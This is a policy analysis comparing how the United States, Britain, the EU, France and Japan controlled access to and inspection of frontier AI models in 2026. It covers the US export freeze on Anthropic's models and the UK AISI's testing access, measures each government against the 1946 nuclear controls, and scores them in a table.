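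One peer said that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to "100% control", and that Britain's growing dependence on US companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. Another saw nothing sinister in the decision, since the Americans had used existing legislation and their own companies had lost the models too. A third claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. This peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address the claim about its results. If AISI had used such a power against Fable 5, British users would have lost the model even earlier.

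Americans got Mythos 5 back first because the trusted partners Lutnick exempted were major US firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Even after Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic still had to work with US officials on access for overseas partners, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. For some foreign institutions, the disruption therefore lasted longer than the eighteen days of formal controls.

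The practical loss was probably small, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick argued that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities, so a British bank lost a better tool but could still look for flaws in its software. The experts still thought the controls disarmed Western defenders. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read the research that alarmed the government. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports her argument that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability in question without making its models worse at repairing software.

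The episode also showed how an imported model differs from an imported machine. Reddie explains that the weights of such models stay in the United States and customers abroad use them through cloud services. Foreign customers of Fable 5 had never held a copy, so they could not keep running it. A country that bought an American reactor in the 1950s kept the reactor even if relations later worsened, although it might run short of fuel.

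### The EU's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited five months for a version of Mythos. AISI had tested the first version before its launch in April, and Japan got access in early June. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate, and Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May.

The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Such access was a reasonable worry, because an agency that uses a model to search for weaknesses in its own network may reveal them to whoever runs the model. The American directive then complicated the talks. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would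 not get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

OpenAI had given ENISA access sooner than Anthropic did. Regnier said in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The effects of depending on American technology therefore differed by company, even under the same US government.

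From 2 August the Commission also had a legal power to demand access to models on the EU market. Anthropic gave ENISA access less than six weeks later, so the power may have helped, although Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The power belongs to the Commission rather than ENISA, and it would be hard to use for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic offered that version only to American organisations and could argue that it had never put it on the European market. A developer can avoid European inspection by not offering a model in Europe, but then European defenders can't use it.

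### The request to withhold models from AISI

Britain's access had looked more secure. But AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

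Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, explained the omission in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to Mint, he also wrote that AISI's trusted relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The letter showed that Anthropic had not singled Britain out, but also that AISI's record and expertise had not earned it an exception. Testing "a range of models" is also a weaker promise than testing every important one.

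Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. The companies had released three new models on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

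That reason is plausible, because a model that finds flaws quickly is most dangerous before anyone has used it to repair them. The claim about past policy is harder to judge. AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which fits the claim only if American officials had finished their own reviews early enough. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to or by its own choice.

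The report appeared the week Burnham was in New York, offering Britain to other governments as an "honest broker" on AI. He had little to threaten Washington with and relied on persuasion. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again get the most powerful models before release. *The Telegraph* reported that he had lobbied for the change, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but he also warned against taking "the permanence of any outcome" for granted.

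### What Britain did after the cut-off of 1946

British governments had dealt with a more complete American refusal before. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. British research then helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible. Britain joined the Manhattan Project under an agreement signed in Quebec in August 1943 and sent scientists to work on it, including about two dozen at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

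Congress was largely unaware of that promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended the cooperation. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a few ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The government built reactors at Windscale in north-west England to make plutonium, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the weapon's design. Britain tested the bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in November 1957.

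In the summer of 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapons information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a defence agreement on 3 July 1958, which has had no expiry date since 2024. The British bomb was one reason for the change in the law. Another was the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which had made President Eisenhower keener to pool Western science. But Britain would not have qualified without a weapons programme of its own.

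Britain had something to trade with the United States before it had an atomic bomb. In January 1948 it let the Americans have the Belgian Congo's uranium ore for two years and gave up its veto over their use of atomic weapons, in return for information on a limited list of subjects. The ore mattered because the Americans were short of uranium and Britain shared control of the supply.

In 2026 Britain could not have repeated this with a frontier model. The table compares its position then and now.

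| What the work needs | Britain after 1946 | Britain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Scientists who had helped to build the American bomb | AISI's testers, and Google DeepMind's London staff, who work for an American-owned company |
| Supplies | A share in the control of Congolese uranium | Arm's processor designs, but few large data centres for AI |
| Organisation | A secret state project with high priority for money and materials | Private start-ups with some public investment |
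| Time | A 1945 design was still a powerful weapon in 1952 | A model two years old is far behind the best |

Computing power is scarce across Europe, which has only 5% of the world's AI capacity, according to CFG, a Brussels think tank. Time may be the greater problem. Penney's team needed more than five years to match a weapon the Americans already had, but the weapon was still worth having. Grimm imagines a government trying to secure a server with the two-year-old GPT-4o while its attacker uses Mythos. If a British team took five years to match Mythos, its model would be of little use against attackers in 2031.

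Lionel Tarassenko, the peer who later proposed legal powers for AISI, was more hopeful. He told the Lords in June that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He declared an interest as a senior adviser to the institute. A model that cheap could keep many public services running if an American supplier cut Britain off, but it would be unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws. Britain could also run Chinese models that anyone can download, though Tarassenko ruled those out "for obvious reasons". The experts who wrote to Lutnick put them only months behind the best American models.

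### What an importer can still control

The objection is convincing for some parts of a nuclear-style posture. An ally can't own OpenAI, keep weights secret when an American company holds them in Virginia, or deny other countries a model it doesn't control. But governments can regulate much of what happens on their own territory without possessing a frontier model.

The EU can order a model off its market no matter where the developer trained it. Any country could go further by requiring companies to get a licence before they offer a powerful model to its citizens. This requirement would cover American models as fully as domestic ones, but it would not stop companies from training such models or protect the country from an attacker abroad.

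A government could require permission for any very large training job in its data centres. The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal on early access was a milder version. Europe has so little of the world's computing capacity that American developers could easily go elsewhere, but such a rule would bind Mistral in France and Cosine in Britain.

Ministers could require security vetting for engineers who handle the most capable models. In Britain, this could cover Google DeepMind's London staff, even though the company is American-owned. The company might respond by moving the sensitive work to California, and Britain would then lose some of the expertise it still has.

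**Investment.** Britain and France already screen foreign purchases of AI companies, so they could stop a buyer from abroad taking over a future DeepMind.

Depending on American models therefore can't explain why an ally had no licensing or vetting at home. Canada, for instance, could have vetted engineers at Cohere, whose models are Canadian. Ministers may have had good reasons not to impose such controls, such as wanting to keep the few developers they had. But a government that thought frontier AI was as dangerous as plutonium would probably have made greater sacrifices to control it.

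### Whether strict rules delay access

Countries that depend on American models also worry that developers will release models late, or not at all, where rules are strict. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The report compares their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and uses public sources to assess the most likely reason for each difference.

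Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The researchers counted 68 cases in all, so a model delayed or withheld in both places seems to count twice. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation. Another nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

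Few of these delays involved the most capable models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited for such a model once, for 71 days, but only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could build on that model from the same day as Americans. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a public release in Britain or the EU.

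Most of the regulatory delays came from data-protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) makes the same point. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

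The study is also limited to four American companies, and it counts a minor update the same as a major new model. Companies seldom explain a delay fully, so the researchers sometimes had to infer the cause. The study has not been formally peer reviewed. It includes no country that required a licence for frontier models, so it can't show what a nuclear-style law would do. Such a law would probably cause longer delays than data protection did, because a company would have to wait for permission each time.

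Smith cites the study against Britain's new clause on AI suppliers, and is right that the researchers estimate regulation was the main cause of the delays. But the delays became rarer as companies gained experience and regulators clarified how the law applied. This suggests that vague rules cause some of the harm, so the clause's unwritten details may deter companies more than its inspections do.

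The researchers suggest that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. AISI's loss of early access to American models in September supports this view, since Britain had no frontier AI law at the time. Mild rules may still encourage companies to release models promptly, but they can't stop Washington from restricting access, so a government that gives up safeguards to keep its access could lose it anyway.

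### What allies have to bargain with

The developers are useful to US allies because they want foreign customers. OpenAI said of the limits on GPT-5.6 that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said he was interested in offering Mythos to allied governments. But the developers' interest in exports helps an ally only while the US government allows exports, as Anthropic's foreign customers found on 12 June.

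Grimm puts more hope in security institutes. In an essay written just before the June directive, he argued that expert staff who deal with the laboratories every day are the best way for European governments to get reliable access. He wanted Germany's newly announced institute to copy AISI's higher pay and fast hiring, and he considered the EU's AI Office too slow to recruit. AISI tested Mythos before its launch, while ENISA waited until September, which partly supports his argument. AISI's loss of access the same month shows the argument's limit, because the White House can still ask a company to stop giving access that an institute has earned through its expertise.

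Grimm was equally doubtful about making governments buy European models. He said Mistral's Medium 3.5 performed worse than GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and cost fourteen times as much. If three large governments together paid Mistral $3 billion a year, that would equal only about 6% of Anthropic's revenue. These figures weaken Mensch's case for European AI as a way to catch up, but they matter less for the aim he stressed after the June shutdown, which was to have AI that still works after a cut-off.

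Kendall's idea of leverage over the supply chain had some funding, since the minister who answered the Lords in June cited a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The Netherlands has the clearest such leverage through ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But withholding those machines would hurt European companies, which need the chips too, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts that the machines contain. No ally is known to have demanded access to American models in return for access to ASML's machines.

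Grimm's boldest proposal is to copy Britain's nuclear arrangements. Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but relies on the United States to maintain the Trident missiles that carry them. American developers could similarly install their best models on isolated computers in Europe, for use by each government's security agencies. Updates might arrive a few weeks late, but nobody could switch off the installed copy from abroad. This would address the problem of June 2026 better than any testing agreement.

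But Britain obtained American missiles only after it had built its own warheads and signed the 1958 agreement. Most European governments would have nothing comparable to contribute, and the arrangement would require the United States to let copies of its most valuable model weights leave the country. The White House was unlikely to agree to export them soon, since in September it didn't even want AISI to test new models until American officials had reviewed them.

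## Whether any ally came closer to a nuclear-style posture than the United States

No ally could have barred foreigners from Claude, because none of them controlled it, but each government chose how far to go with the powers it had. The scores below roughly compare those choices across the six components of a nuclear-style posture. They are illustrative, and a careful reader could give different ones. They are useful mainly for showing which disagreements would change the result.

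### Five governments and six components

A government scores 0 on a component if it has done nothing, 1 if its measure is voluntary or only proposed, 2 if the measure is binding but partial or unused, and 3 if it is binding and officials have applied it. Military programmes don't impose binding rules, so in that row a government scores 1 for buying from willing suppliers and 2 or 3 for directing the work itself.

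Each score records the furthest point a government reached by early December 2026, even if it later reversed course. The first five rows cover only models that companies build and sell. What an army does with its own models counts only in the last row. France's column leaves out EU law, which also applies there.

Only proposals made by governments count in this comparison. That excludes Alex Sobel's bill in Britain to ban superintelligence, as well as a similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes.

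| Component | United States | UK | EU | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership or licensing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secrecy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denial | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| State programme for military use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total, equal weights (out of 18)** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total, denial and secrecy doubled (out of 24)** | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
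| **Total, inspection doubled (out of 21)** | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Several of these scores are open to dispute:

- US licensing gets 1 because developers have let officials influence their releases, while Trump's June order expressly refuses to create a licence.
- US vetting gets 0 because officials vetted the first customers for GPT-5.6, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but are not known to have investigated the engineers who built it.
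- US denial gets 3 because Commerce barred foreigners from two models and Anthropic complied, if only for eighteen days.
- UK inspection gets 1 because AISI tests by consent and the new AI clause was not known to be in force, whether Smith's broad reading of it or Miller's narrow one is right.
- EU licensing gets 0 because a developer has to notify the Commission of a powerful model but doesn't have to wait for permission.
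- EU secrecy gets 0 because developers must guard their most capable models against theft but may also publish the weights.
- EU inspection gets 2 because the Commission has demanded information but is not known to have used its new powers to test a model or stop one.
- French inspection gets a rather generous 1, since INESIA can evaluate models but can't demand them.
- The French military programme gets 2 because the defence ministry directs its own projects but is not known to have built a frontier model.
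- Japanese inspection gets 1 because the orders and fines exist only in outline.

The United States ranks first under all three weightings. Doubling the weight of denial and secrecy, which are among the best signs of weapons control, increases its lead and leaves the allies in the same order. Doubling the weight of inspection moves the EU above Britain and level with France.

But the American lead depends heavily on the score for denial. By early December no known order was keeping foreigners from an American model, so a reader who scored only the position on that date would give the United States 0 for denial. It would then tie with France on 3 under equal weights, and again if denial and secrecy counted double. If inspection counted double, it would tie with France and the EU on 4. A compromise score of 2 for denial, because Commerce has kept the power in reserve, would leave the United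 States first under every weighting.

Leaving EU law out of France's column also affects the comparison. France and the EU together score 4 under equal weights and 6 if inspection counts double. Under either weighting, they score less than the United States does with the directive but more than it does without it.

### The American claim to first place

Some American critics would think a 1 for licensing is too low. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. After the June directive, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July officials approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but didn't publish it. The Center is liberal, but the complaint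 also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and only after a model was on sale.

Just Security takes the opposite view of the June order, arguing that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried. That is probably right about the law, but a company may comply with a request that has no legal force if it has just seen what happened to a competitor. If US licensing scored 2, as the critics' view implies, the United States would rank first under every weighting, even without the directive.

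Still, these critics compare Trump's actions with his own promises, not with what allied governments did. The better argument that the United States came closest to a nuclear-style posture is that it alone denied foreigners, including allies, access to a model.

Commerce may not have had the power, a legal question that the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology or its source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. Fable users type questions and receive answers without seeing the weights.

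Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where the rules on release inside the country don't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This seems a good answer for customers, but it is much weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly, as the essay accepts.

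Washington was also inconsistent in denying AI technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments to China of the H200, the chip at issue. In 1946, by contrast, Congress forbade the Atomic Energy Commission to give fissionable material to any foreign government. The administration's approach in 2026 was less consistent, since it approved chips for its main rival in the spring and cut its allies off from a finished model in June.

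The claim that the United States came closest to a nuclear-style posture would no longer hold if an allied government issued a binding order that kept a model from foreigners for more than eighteen days. A court ruling against Commerce would weaken the claim less, since the shutdown would still have happened, but it would make another shutdown much harder. The unpublished framework could strengthen the claim. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does stop them, and developers treat it as binding, American restrictions on foreign access continued after 30 June.

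### The EU's standing powers

In early December 2026, the EU was the only one of the five governments that could legally compel a developer to open its model to officials. RUSI contrasts the Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models, which have a published legal basis, with an American preview that depends on a classified threshold. That contrast provides most of the argument that the EU came closest to a nuclear-style posture, but RUSI does not draw this conclusion, and no one is known to have done so in print.

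Regulatory power may make cooperation harder. RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI, which can't punish developers, has found them more cooperative. The EU's Code of Practice also asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, so companies can argue about how much access to give.

Even a full score for inspection would not make the EU closely resemble the United States of 1946, because civil nuclear regulators also inspect and the EU scores zero on the components that belong mainly to weapons control. If the Commission used its powers to test a model or take one off the market, the EU's inspection score would rise to 3. With inspection counted double, the EU would then have 6 points, all from inspection, which is one fewer than the United States has with the directive included.

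The best test of the European claim would be a developer's first serious refusal to comply. If a developer withheld its weights after an attack and the Commission only negotiated, or if the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's emergency powers, the EU would have a strict law that it couldn't use in an emergency.

### Eighteen days against a permanent law

The American directive has so far had far more severe effects than the Commission's new powers. It made two of the world's most capable models unavailable to everyone within hours. In the first four months of the Commission's powers, the only known effect was that companies had to answer questions.

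The directive may also have influenced other developers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Fable shutdown, and the Center for American Progress sees the use of export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It is hard to say how much the directive contributed to OpenAI's decision, because the company was already discussing its plans with the government. But a developer deciding in December whether to refuse an official request would certainly remember the June directive.

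European law shapes companies' long-term plans more, because they can read its conditions in advance but can't know whether Lutnick or a successor will write another letter.

EU law isn't strictly permanent either. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that in the first half of 2025 the Commission withdrew a planned AI liability law and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in introducing the AI Act's rules. The Trump administration was also lobbying against the Act. But weakening the Act requires a proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member governments, whereas Lutnick ended his measure with a second letter.

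The EU's powers are stronger evidence of a posture than the US directive, because a posture is a lasting arrangement. The directive is better evidence of what a government will do when it is alarmed. The nuclear controls of 1946 were both severe and lasting. Neither the United States nor the EU had matched them in 2026, because the severe US measures lasted eighteen days and the EU had barely used its lasting law.

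The next Congress could change the comparison. The Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. The bill would give the United States a permanent law, though one closer to the EU's civil rules than to the Atomic Energy Acts. Another bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That ban would deny chips to a rival, whereas the June directive kept finished models from allies.

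### British expertise and warnings

Grimm considers Britain's AISI the best-performing institute of its kind and credits it with a large part in making Mythos's hacking abilities known. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed body in its field. AISI tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon after American companies resumed sharing models with it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

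This evidence supports the claim that Britain led in expertise, but expertise isn't one of the six components. A nuclear inspector needs both knowledge and the right to enter a plant, and Britain had built up the knowledge first.

Burnham's warning in November was also among the gravest from any head of government. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. AISI's letter was dated 29 November, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, and Burnham spoke the next day.

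Others had used equally grave language before him. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on human extinction in her 2023 annual address (Csernatoni, 2024, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Neither she nor Burnham followed the warning with an exceptional measure. Von der Leyen already had a product law under negotiation, and Burnham asked companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street.

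The claim about expertise would fail if another government's testers repeatedly found dangers that AISI had missed. Separately, Britain's place in the table could soon improve. Once the AI clause is in force, the UK's inspection score would rise to 2, because the clause is binding but gives no known power to stop training. Britain would then have 5 points with inspection doubled, more than France or the EU.

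### The French military programme

The French defence ministry made the nuclear comparison itself when Vautrin placed defence AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence. There is a good case that France meets the sixth component, because it is the only one of the five governments known to have a state agency that trains models for the armed forces on its own classified supercomputer.

Writing in June, however, Grimm found no published evidence that European armed forces or security services had used frontier models operationally, and he noted that France planned to use Mistral's less capable systems. The Pentagon was already receiving new models on release, and by its own count more than a million people, half its staff, were using AI in their work. The Manhattan Project combined state direction with the most advanced work in the field. France came closer to this in state direction of the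 work, while the United States was far ahead in using the best models.

France also wanted its main civil developer free of the kind of control Congress imposed in 1946. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022, but in late 2023, after Mistral was founded, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation instead. Kraus connects the change to Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and Mistral co-founder, had warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

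Much of the evidence on military programmes is secret, so the scores in this row are the least certain. The French claim would no longer hold if the Pentagon were found to be directing the training of its own frontier model. It would be weaker if AMIAD were found to be doing little more than adapting Mistral's products, and France's score would fall to 1. A frontier model trained from scratch on Asgard would raise the score to 3.

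### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

The low scores also suggest that none of the five adopted a nuclear-style posture. With equal weighting, the United States gets a third of the available points, and half of those come from one withdrawn directive. None of the five scores any points for secrecy or vetting. Congress treated both as essential in 1946 because a bomb design could not be recovered once it was in the wrong hands. A model's weights can't be recovered either, yet developers in all five places may still publish them.

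Kraus's account of 2025 suggests that G7 and NATO governments did not fear AI as they had feared nuclear weapons. That June, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that didn't contain the word "safety". NATO planned to introduce new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need and accepted some extra risk to move faster.

But Kraus was writing in August 2025, and part of his argument is now out of date. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face came in 2026, and since then Britain and Japan have proposed new duties for developers and the Commission has started using its powers. These moves back towards control weaken the claim that democracies are retreating from AI safety, but they mostly resemble civil safety regulation and don't show that any democracy is moving towards weapons control.

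The comparison warrants some scepticism. Grimm draws on Britain's Trident arrangements himself, but calls comparisons between AI and earlier dual-use technologies "somewhat treacherous". Csernatoni advises asking who benefits from describing AI as a danger on a par with nuclear annihilation. AI companies that make such comparisons are also advertising how powerful their products are.

Adding up the scores can also mislead, because equal scores can reflect different aims. France scores 2 for its military programme and the EU scores 2 for inspection, but the French defence ministry wants more capable AI for its soldiers, while the Commission wants safer AI for its citizens. A government could raise its total by doing more of either without coming closer to the combination that Congress created in 1946. The individual rows are more informative because they also show what is missing.

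The view that nobody adopted a nuclear-style posture would be false if a law required a licence to train a frontier model, kept the model's weights secret and had the state investigate its engineers. A single severe measure would not be enough to disprove it, because a posture combines several components. The discovery of measures that governments have kept quiet might also disprove it. Commerce's "is-informed" letters are confidential by design, and the public learned of the June directive on the day it arrived only because Anthropic announced it.
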